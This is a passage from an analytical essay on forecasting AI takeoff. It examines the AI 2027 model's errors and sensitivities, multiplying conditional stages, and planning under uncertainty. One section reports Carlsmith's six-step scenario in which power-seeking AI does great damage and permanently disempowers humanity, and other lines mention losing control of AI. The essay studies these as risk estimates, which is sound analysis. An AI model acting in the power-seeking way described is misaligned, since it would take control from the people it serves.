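Most large language models since 2018 have been transformers, a design Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips, while the recurrent networks it replaced had to process them in order. This looks like another case of the hardware lottery, and later experiments allow a partial test of that explanation.

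In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an older kind of image-recognition network with as much computing power as the best image transformers had received. It matched their performance, which suggests that much of the transformers' apparent superiority came from larger training runs.

The evidence from language models is less clear. Also in 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, which reads a text in order and keeps a compressed summary of it, so long texts take much less computation to process. In 2024, Nvidia researchers compared the designs using models with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The pure Mamba models were worse at tasks such as copying exact details from earlier in a text. A hybrid, in which only about 7% of the layers used the transformer's main mechanism, scored an average of 2.65 points higher than the ordinary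 transformer on 12 standard tests. But in 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax, which had built large models with a less computationally demanding alternative to that mechanism, went back to the standard version. Its engineers reported that the alternative gave weaker results on reasoning with many steps and had less mature software.

The transformer therefore has advantages from accumulated software and experience, but switching away from it seems only moderately difficult. Companies train new models every few months anyway, and can change a few layers each time. Lock-in to the hardware is probably much deeper, because replacing it would require new chips, factories and programming tools. Even Mamba was designed to run efficiently on graphics chips. All these experiments thus compare related designs developed on the same kind of hardware. They are good evidence that AI progress does not depend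 on one model design, but they cannot show how well a method that needed quite different hardware would have done after equal investment.

### Convergence before the milestone, lock-in after it

Stories about an AI takeoff often combine two assumptions. The first is convergence before a decisive milestone, such as AI that can replace human researchers, so that if one developer stops, another will get there by much the same route. The second is lock-in after the milestone, so that whoever reaches it first keeps the lead permanently. The two are compatible, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Several companies have released similar models, which supports convergence and, if anything, counts against lock-in so far, since rivals have kept up with the early leaders.

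Lock-in after the milestone requires a lead that grows, as in Arthur's model. Suppose two companies' AI software doubles in performance every six months and one company is three months ahead. Its software is about 1.4 times as good, and that ratio holds as long as both keep that pace. If performance starts doubling every month, the same three-month lead makes its software eight times as good. But the lead in months may shrink if rivals can copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or steal its models. So a forecaster needs to estimate whether progress will speed up faster than rivals can catch up.

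AI could also make switching easier. Much of the work of moving to a different chip or model design is rewriting software, which AI already does well. A takeoff might therefore weaken some forms of technical lock-in while strengthening the position of whoever controls the most chips. To test this, researchers could measure whether the gap between the leading developers widens as AI does more of their research, and how long others take to reproduce a new method.

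## Stress-testing a forecast model

Some forecasts of an AI takeoff come with a computer model that anyone can rerun under different assumptions. *AI 2027* is a useful case because its code is public, critics found mistakes in it, and enough time has passed to compare the scenario with events.

### What the original model took in and put out

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model behind the scenario's early dates. The model estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast. This is a somewhat higher standard than the later Automated Coder milestone.

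The simpler of their two methods extends the trend METR measured in AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can finish at a given success rate, here 80%. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, the figure for a leading model of early 2025. They assumed the first doubling would take about 4.5 months, and gave a 40 to 45% chance that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The program also allows for AI speeding up research along the way, and repeats the calculation with values drawn at random from a range for each input.

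The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best human results on the RE-Bench research problems. It then adds time for each remaining gap, such as coping with very large programs. Most of these additions are guesses. Lifland allowed 6 months for AI to learn to work without tests that show whether the code is right, and a group of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed 18.

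The table gives the median year for a superhuman coder, with the 80% range in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
| Gaps method | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

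All these forecasts assume there will be no major catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption. They predict a date, and don't support the claim that nobody has a choice.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides the automation of AI research into three stages. AI first takes over coding, then acquires research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself without human researchers.

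With Lifland's median values and an accelerating curve, the old time horizon method gave a date of January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new model gives December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference come from AI speeding up research much less in the new model before it can do all the coding. The old method treated each software improvement as no harder to find than the last. Changed input estimates, slower growth in chips and staff, and the computing power needed for experiments each account for about a year.

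A coding error had also made the old dates too early. In one example, Lifland and Jurkovic intended AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point to the superhuman coder, but the program used 3.06. They later estimated that the error had moved the dates about nine months earlier.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. The original 80% ranges covered uncertainty about the inputs but could not cover mistakes in the program itself. Lifland had allowed for such mistakes by instinct when he chose 2030 over the model's earlier dates.

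### Changing the starting value

A simple test of any forecast is to change where it starts. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose AI can finish tasks that take a person 1 hour and has to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That takes 7.4 doublings, or 33 months at a constant 4.5 months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the time for n doublings is

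4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This comes to about 24 months. The next table repeats the calculation for lower starting points.

| Starting task length | Months at a constant rate | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 | 24 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 34 |
| 1 second | 86 | 39 |
| 1 nanosecond | 221 | 45 |

Starting from 1 minute adds 27 months at a constant rate but only about 10 on the accelerating curve. The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings remain. The date therefore depends very little on what AI can do today.

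A computational physicist who writes as titotal made this objection in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which also describes how a Reddit user reran the program with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The single most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, because the starting value had almost no effect on the accelerating curve. The median did move, to 2035, because the program also includes curves that do not accelerate.

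This result arises partly because the test lowers the starting point but leaves the first doubling at 4.5 months. If doublings get faster because long tasks are easier to extend than short ones, an AI that can manage only 1-minute tasks should be on an earlier, slower part of the same curve. Its next doubling would take 8.4 months, and the lower start would add 39 months instead of 10. The original program tied the 4.5 months to the starting date, so titotal's objection is sound, but a curve that tied doubling time to task length could meet it.

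Lifland moved some way in that direction in May 2025 by making acceleration more likely as tasks get longer. He argues that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. titotal doubts this, because an amateur can often do a week's job by following tutorials while a year's job takes experience, and because AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Neither offers a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

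### Swapping the curve

titotal then fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Each has three adjustable constants, and they fit about equally well. One reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months at that date. titotal also drew six curves to show how many stories a person could defend with the same data. The table gives the dates on which they reach the two finishing lines.

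| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's six weeks | Reaches Lifland's ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The original model with Jurkovic's median values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024 continues at a constant rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run rate continues | 2031 | 2035 |
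| Growth levels off | never | never |

titotal endorses none of these. No company had a superhuman coder by the middle of 2026, so either the two fastest curves were wrong or six weeks was too low a finishing line.

The successor model's forecast also depends on the shape of the growth trend. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with a constant doubling time and kept his other settings, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a constant doubling time of about four months, in line with more recent growth, the forecast was 2030.

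Lifland replied to titotal for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted several criticisms, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and agreed that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary. But they did not accept titotal's conclusion, because their revised model still gave a 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and more than 10% even assuming the trend had no acceleration of its own. They argued that any forecast of this kind needs judgement where data are missing, and challenged critics to produce a better one. titotal declined and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

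*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* finds that much of the dispute is about how closely a model should match past data, and that titotal sometimes asks for too close a match. That is a fair point about fit, because a curve that matched all 11 points perfectly could still be wrong about 2030. But it is also a reason not to give any one accelerating curve 40% of the probability, and to widen the forecast as more curves fit the data.

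### Varying one input at a time

Changing one input at a time shows which inputs matter. The table fixes the illustrative start at 1 hour and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and varies how much faster each doubling is than the one before.

| Reduction in each doubling time | Months to reach one month of work | Months to reach ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 | 64 |
| 5% | 28 | 47 |
| 10% | 24 | 35 |
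| 15% | 21 | 27 |
| 20% | 18 | 22 |

The reduction matters much more when the finishing line is far away. Moving that line from one month of work to ten years adds 31 months to the forecast at a constant rate, but only 4 at a 20% reduction. Someone who tested the finishing line only on the fastest curve would wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered, so it helps to vary inputs in pairs too. The original program left out one of its largest uncertainties by fixing the reduction at 10% in every accelerating run. Lifland corrected this in May 2025.

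He also published the effect of each change he made that month. Accounting properly for diminishing returns to research delayed the median by 13 months in the time horizon method and 8 in the gaps method. No other change moved either median by more than 5 months. The result depended mainly on how much AI was expected to speed up its own development, which is also the input with the least data behind it.

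By August 2026 the forecasters had a method with fewer hidden choices. Lifland and colleagues defined coding uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows what happens when one of the three values changes.

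| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in April | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Here the result depends little on the endpoint and a good deal on the starting value. That is much better than the reverse, because people can measure the present uplift, though they have not measured it well so far. Staff may overrate their tools, and METR thought its own figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

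The forecasters compared this method with two others, based on time horizons and on company revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is only weak support, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and used the same forecast of future computing power. Lifland had also seen the result of the simple uplift method before choosing his own values for it.

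### Running the model on the past

titotal ran the original program backwards to see what it implied about earlier years. With Jurkovic's median values, AI progress in 2025 should have been about 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain in algorithmic progress was 3 to 30%. The inputs included that estimate, but the equation that joined the present to the future did not respect it when extended into the past. Lifland did not answer this point in detail, since he had already replaced much of that part of the program.

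A hindcast, which hides the later data from the model, is a harder test. METR found that time horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024. A forecaster who used the slower rate at the start of 2024 would have expected time horizons to become 3.3 times as long in a year, but at the faster rate they became about 11 times as long. This difference favours a model that allows growth to speed up, but it cannot show whether the change was a lasting acceleration or a single jump. The 11 data points also allow only a few such tests, whereas Farmer and Lafond could run thousands with their records of product costs.

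The result of a test also depends on which forecast is tested. The website for *AI 2027* showed a graph of rising time horizons that many readers took for the model's prediction. titotal found that the program had not produced the graph, and Lifland agreed that it did not represent the model. When the *AI 2027* group later compared the forecast with events, time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace on that graph, a clear miss, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, almost a perfect match.

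### Scoring the scenario

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure is an average across several categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the group did not want one subject to dominate.

The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The group judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, though the leading companies were closer together than in the scenario.

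By August the AI Futures Project put overall progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as its central figure. The scenario places an Automated Coder at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 1.75/0.75 = 2.3 years, or until mid-2027. At 60%, it would take until early 2028.

This calculation makes the strong assumption that the whole timeline stretches by the same factor. The graded predictions cover a period in which AI was helping people do research, so they cannot test the later parts of the scenario, in which AI replaces human researchers.

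A pace of 65 or 75% was also unsurprising. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had suggested that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, which means events should turn out slower about four times in five. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected less than happened. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

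### Revisions in both directions

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2028, and Lifland's for a superhuman coder was 2030. Their forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table gives their medians for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
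| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the April change. New models had kept to the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of 4 months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It may be right, but it was a change in his judgement of what an Automated Coder would need, which no measurement required.

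The August forecasts also differ slightly in what they predict. The group had never been clear about whether its dates allowed for government action, and it decided that from then on they would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This change, rather than evidence about AI, could explain some of the shift in dates since April.

People who use evidence well cannot know which way their next revision will go, because if they did, they would make it at once. We would expect them to revise in both directions, and such revisions are harder to explain if the authors were simply defending a date. In December 2025, Kokotajlo also wrote down what would change his mind. He would expect earlier dates if AI revenue quadrupled in 2026 and later ones if it only doubled.

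This is good evidence that the authors are open to correction, but it does not make their model accurate. Its central date moved by five years when they rebuilt it, and Lifland's median then moved by about two years within eight months. Readers can learn very little from such a model's median alone. The ranges are more informative, and in August Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

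### The November surprise

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace led to the largest revision. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times the historical rate, a speed the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 unless someone substantially and deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

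AI could be behind the scenario on the graded measures and ahead of it on the speed-up because the grades measure how far AI has come and the speed-up measures how fast it is moving. If the 75% pace had held until November, 19 months after publication, AI would have covered about 14 months of the story and been five months behind, even while moving at the scenario's speed for the following April.

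The measure had also changed. In February the group marked AI's contribution to research as behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. That estimate was an educated guess from outside the companies, while METR's staff had seen internal data. If the November figure is correct and applies beyond Anthropic, the graded measures should start catching up with the scenario in 2027. If they stay at 75% of its pace, either the speed-up was overestimated or those measures don't capture the progress that matters.

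An event with a 4% chance does not refute a model, but it does favour any rival that made the event more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that someone had 80% confidence in the model and 20% in a rival that gave the speed-up a 40% chance. Confidence in the model should then fall to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 29%

The true fall should be smaller, because the speed-up is an estimate with wide error bars and not something anyone directly observed.

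Lifland and colleagues responded to the surprise partly by keeping the model and discarding every simulated run that did not match the new estimate. The remaining runs give a median date of February 2027 for SAR. When the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because growth from that level looked less abrupt. Filtering this way is reasonable if the model is sound and only its inputs were wrong. But even with Kokotajlo's settings, it discards more than 96% of the runs. The remaining runs also share whatever structure made the speed-up look so unlikely. The group considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

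Simpler calculations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. One extended the recent pace in a straight line and still reached SAR by the end of 2027, so the forecast depends less on assuming further acceleration. However, most of the calculations used METR's report or Anthropic's figures, so errors in those sources would affect them too.

### Replies to the November forecast

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks much closer, but he calls the report only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people have begun to expect superintelligence that year. He also thinks many forecasters were correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster progress for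 months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step after SAR. In the AI Futures Model, once an AI can do AI research, that research also leads it to master other expert work. Many people who expect slower progress think this step depends on collecting data in fields outside AI, which METR did not study. This is the strongest of the objections because Tadepalli accepts all the new evidence and shows that it bears on only one stage. The 35 to 65% forecast for expert-level AI before 2028 therefore depends much more on the model than the SAR forecast does.

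Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the measurements. At an 80% success rate, benchmark scores implied task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents managed on real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's managed. *AI 2027* implied task lengths more than 110 times as long.

The original model already allowed for some of this gap. Lifland thought a superhuman coder had to handle six months of real work, and because METR's tasks are tidier, he set the requirement on them 20 times higher. A 41-fold gap would add only about one doubling to that requirement. Jurkovic's six-week requirement included no such allowance. But Naam also found that the gap was widening, and that between June and October OpenAI's real task lengths had grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If that continues, no fixed allowance will remain large enough.

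## Breaking a narrative into conditional forecasts

Tadepalli could accept the new evidence about AI research and still doubt that superintelligence would follow, because the AI Futures Project had defined its milestones separately. Most stories about the future are harder to break into separate forecasts. A reader has to work out which events the story depends on, how likely each one is if the earlier ones happen, and which assumptions are unstated.

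### Multiplying the stages

A story with stages A, B and C comes true only if all three happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. A narrative can be unlikely as a whole even if each step is likely. If five stages each have an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or 33%. At 90% each, the total is 59%, and at 60% it is 8%.

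*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides a scenario in which humans lose control of AI into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
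| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

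Carlsmith called these numbers rough and unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from roughly 1% to 40%. Small changes to the steps compound, so adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise the total from 5% to 12%.

The separate steps are more useful than the total because they show where people disagree. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, went through the same six steps and reached an overall estimate of 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. They gave the first three steps probabilities of 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than his, and the last three 25%, 5% and 40%, all much lower. They were more confident than he was that capable AI would come and would be hard to make safe, but they expected people to contain the damage.

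### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, warned against this style of reasoning in 2016. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

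Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply the probabilities of stages tend to make three mistakes. They forget that success at the early stages should raise their estimates for the later ones. They ignore other routes to the same result. And they avoid assigning very high probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

The first mistake can be very large. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at every stage, or weak, with a 10% chance at every stage. Someone who considers each stage on its own will correctly give it 50%, and six stages at 50% come to 1.6%. But the true chance of passing all six is

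0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 27%

A candidate who passes the first stage is probably a strong one, so the chance of passing the second is already 82%.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Silver's 2% may have been a reasonable estimate at the time. Four stages at 40% each, followed by one at 90% and one at 80%, also come to about 2%, but would have given Trump a 72% chance once he had passed the fourth. In that case, Silver's error was in his estimates for the later stages.

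For an example of a second route, take the five-stage story with a 33% chance, and suppose it describes how automated AI research leads to superintelligence. If that chain breaks somewhere, human researchers with more computing power might still succeed. If they would have a 20% chance in that case, the total is

0.33 + 0.67 × 0.20 = 46%

The 20% must be the chance of success given that the first route has failed. If the most likely cause of failure is a shortage of chips, which would also hold back human researchers, that chance might be only 5%, which would make the total 36%. An enthusiast can misuse this calculation too, by listing many routes and giving each a modest probability.

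The second route raises the probability that superintelligence will arrive, but not the probability that it will arrive through the listed stages, which is still 33%. Carlsmith similarly describes his estimate as a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for routes that skip one of his steps.

Yudkowsky's other target was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and that two examples were too few to show that the method usually fails. Businesses routinely use the method to predict how many visitors to a website will end up buying something, and it works fairly well. This is a good defence of multiplying probabilities, but a business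 can measure what share of visitors gets past each step, and nobody has such data on superintelligence.

People who skip the multiplication make a different mistake. Older experiments quoted by Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, found that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. A sensible forecaster therefore estimates the outcome both ways, by multiplying the stages and by considering it directly, and then looks for the reason the results differ. Multiplying the superforecasters' six figures gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. The mistake Yudkowsky describes may explain some of that gap, and some may arise because the figures are group medians, whose product does not generally equal the median of the forecasters' individual products.

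### Removing a hidden condition

Many forecasts hold only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. To turn such a conditional forecast into an overall one, a reader needs two more numbers: the chance of a slowdown, and the chance of the milestone if there is one. Suppose, for illustration, that a milestone has a 50% chance by some date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall probability is

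0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%

If a slowdown had a 70% chance, the result would be 22%. The gap between 50% and 10% matters because the no-choice claim implies that the two numbers are the same.

A forecast's conditions easily get lost when other people repeat it. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control of AI in a couple of years "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies". Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His estimate also assumes no slowdown, and he wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they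 can keep their models and research secure. If there were a 30% chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown cut the probability to 5% (both invented numbers), his 33% would become about 25% overall.

Lifland and colleagues make their 2027 forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Someone has to define "substantial" in advance, because otherwise a forecaster whose date passes can always find a delay to blame. OpenAI's brief delay of one model presumably doesn't count, but a year-long halt at one company might. If a substantial slowdown does occur, the forecast is neither right nor wrong, because its condition was not met.

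The forecast behind the 10% in the example also needs careful wording. Governments may be most likely to slow AI down when it is already close to the milestone. A large share of futures with a slowdown could then include the milestone, even though every slowdown delays it. A forecast meant to show what a slowdown would achieve should therefore specify when the slowdown starts and how far AI has got by then.

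### Finding the events that would change a forecast

Some stages are much more informative than others about whether the last one will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the most informative events by building "conditional trees". *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions.

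Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their forecast of extinction if it happened or didn't. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how large a revision would be and how likely it is to be needed.

A simplified example shows why an event's probability and its effect on the forecast both matter. Suppose someone's forecast of a disaster is 10%. Event A would raise it to 60% but has only a 1% chance of happening. Event B would raise it to 20% and has a 30% chance. To be consistent, the forecast must fall to 9.5% if A does not happen and to 5.7% if B does not. On average, learning whether A happened would move the forecast by 1 percentage point and learning whether B happened would move it by 6, so B is the better question even though A would raise the forecast more if it happened.

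The researchers compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative. One of the best asked whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. It scored 3.55% of the maximum possible value. A well-known bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer will pass for a human in conversation scored 0.27%. Popular milestones may therefore be poor guides to the outcomes people care about most.

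This evidence is promising but early. Only eight people judged the questions, and they predicted how they would change their minds, which may differ from what they will do. The researchers suggest checking this once answers start to arrive in 2030. The most informative question, at 6.34%, was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. That would be a very late warning. The public can try the method in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which asks for forecasts of extinction with and without each of four earlier events.

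METR (2025) ran a small survey with the Institute on the effects of faster AI research. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how far progress would accelerate, and what this would do to society, under several hypothetical conditions. Conditional questions suit this subject because two people can agree about what AI will soon be able to do and still expect very different consequences.

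### Why forecasts for 2027 and 2050 differ

Recent forecasts of advanced AI are more than twenty years apart, but they do not all predict the same thing.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | The same |
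| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks (TED-AI) | 35 to 65% before 2028 | The same |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To meet its milestone, an AI must be on sale, do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. Most of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

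The median of 2050 also hides a condition. Experts gave an 80% chance that the milestone would arrive before 2100, and only then gave a date. If it arrives before 2100, they put 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. To reach an overall chance of 50%, the conditional figure must be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which falls around 2057. (This is approximate, since it combines group medians.)

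Differences in definition explain only part of the gap. The panel could agree that SAR will arrive in 2027 and still expect AI to take decades to master law or medicine. But TED-AI is about as demanding as the panel's milestone, apart from the limit on cost and the need for agreement. The experts' figures give an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI 35 to 65% before 2028, a difference too large to plausibly come from wording.

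Timing may account for some of it. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The panel's experts expected AI's time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. So the panel was probably expecting too little progress in the short run, though this is much weaker evidence about 2050.

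In their November debate, Erdil and Kokotajlo were more specific about where they disagree. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gives a 10 to 20% chance that within three years AI will keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips until it has made enormous progress. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Tadepalli doubts the later step from AI research to other expert work. It would therefore be useful to ask separately when AI can do AI research, how far progress then accelerates without more chips, how soon AI masters other professions, and whether anyone slows the process down. Physical work needs its own question, because "full automation" could include plumbing while SAR does not.

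### Planning without agreed probabilities

People often have to act before they can settle such disagreements. Two planning methods developed at RAND let them act without first agreeing on probabilities.

RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, sets out five steps for finding and handling them. Suppose a town plans to build a power station for a future AI data centre:

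1. Identify the load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would change the plan. One is that the data centre will need the power for 20 years.
2. Find which of these are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could break them. More efficient chips could break this one.
3. Choose signposts, events that would warn the town that an assumption is failing, such as the company delaying its second building.
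4. Take shaping actions to protect the assumption, such as signing a long contract with the company.
5. Take hedging actions in case it fails anyway, such as building the station in stages.

Mind Tools, a business training company, notes that a specific date can be a very vulnerable assumption in a plan that depends on it. This applies to anyone who plans on superintelligence arriving in 2027 or not arriving until 2050. The method's weakness is that planners can only protect the assumptions they notice.

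Robust decision making uses computers to look for failures people might miss. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) designed it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* for cases where people cannot agree on how the world works, how likely events are, or which results are best. Analysts generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one possible future with one strategy. The analysts propose a strategy, have the computer search for futures in which it does badly, and revise it. They aim for a strategy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

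Lempert and colleagues tested the method on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century, with RAND experts standing in for groups that held different values. None of the fixed policies they tried, from staying on the present course to a crash effort, was robust. Policies that could adapt worked better. They favoured one with a "safety valve", which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cuts from becoming too expensive (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005, *Shaping the Future*). Even this policy did badly in some futures. The test used a simplified computer model, so it is better evidence for adaptable policies in general than for any particular one.

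An invented example shows how such a policy can suit people who disagree about dates. A government is preparing for AI that can do most office work, and the table shows scores from 0 to 100 for three plans.

| Plan | AI arrives within two years | AI arrives in 25 years | Largest shortfall from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 70 | 30 | 60 |
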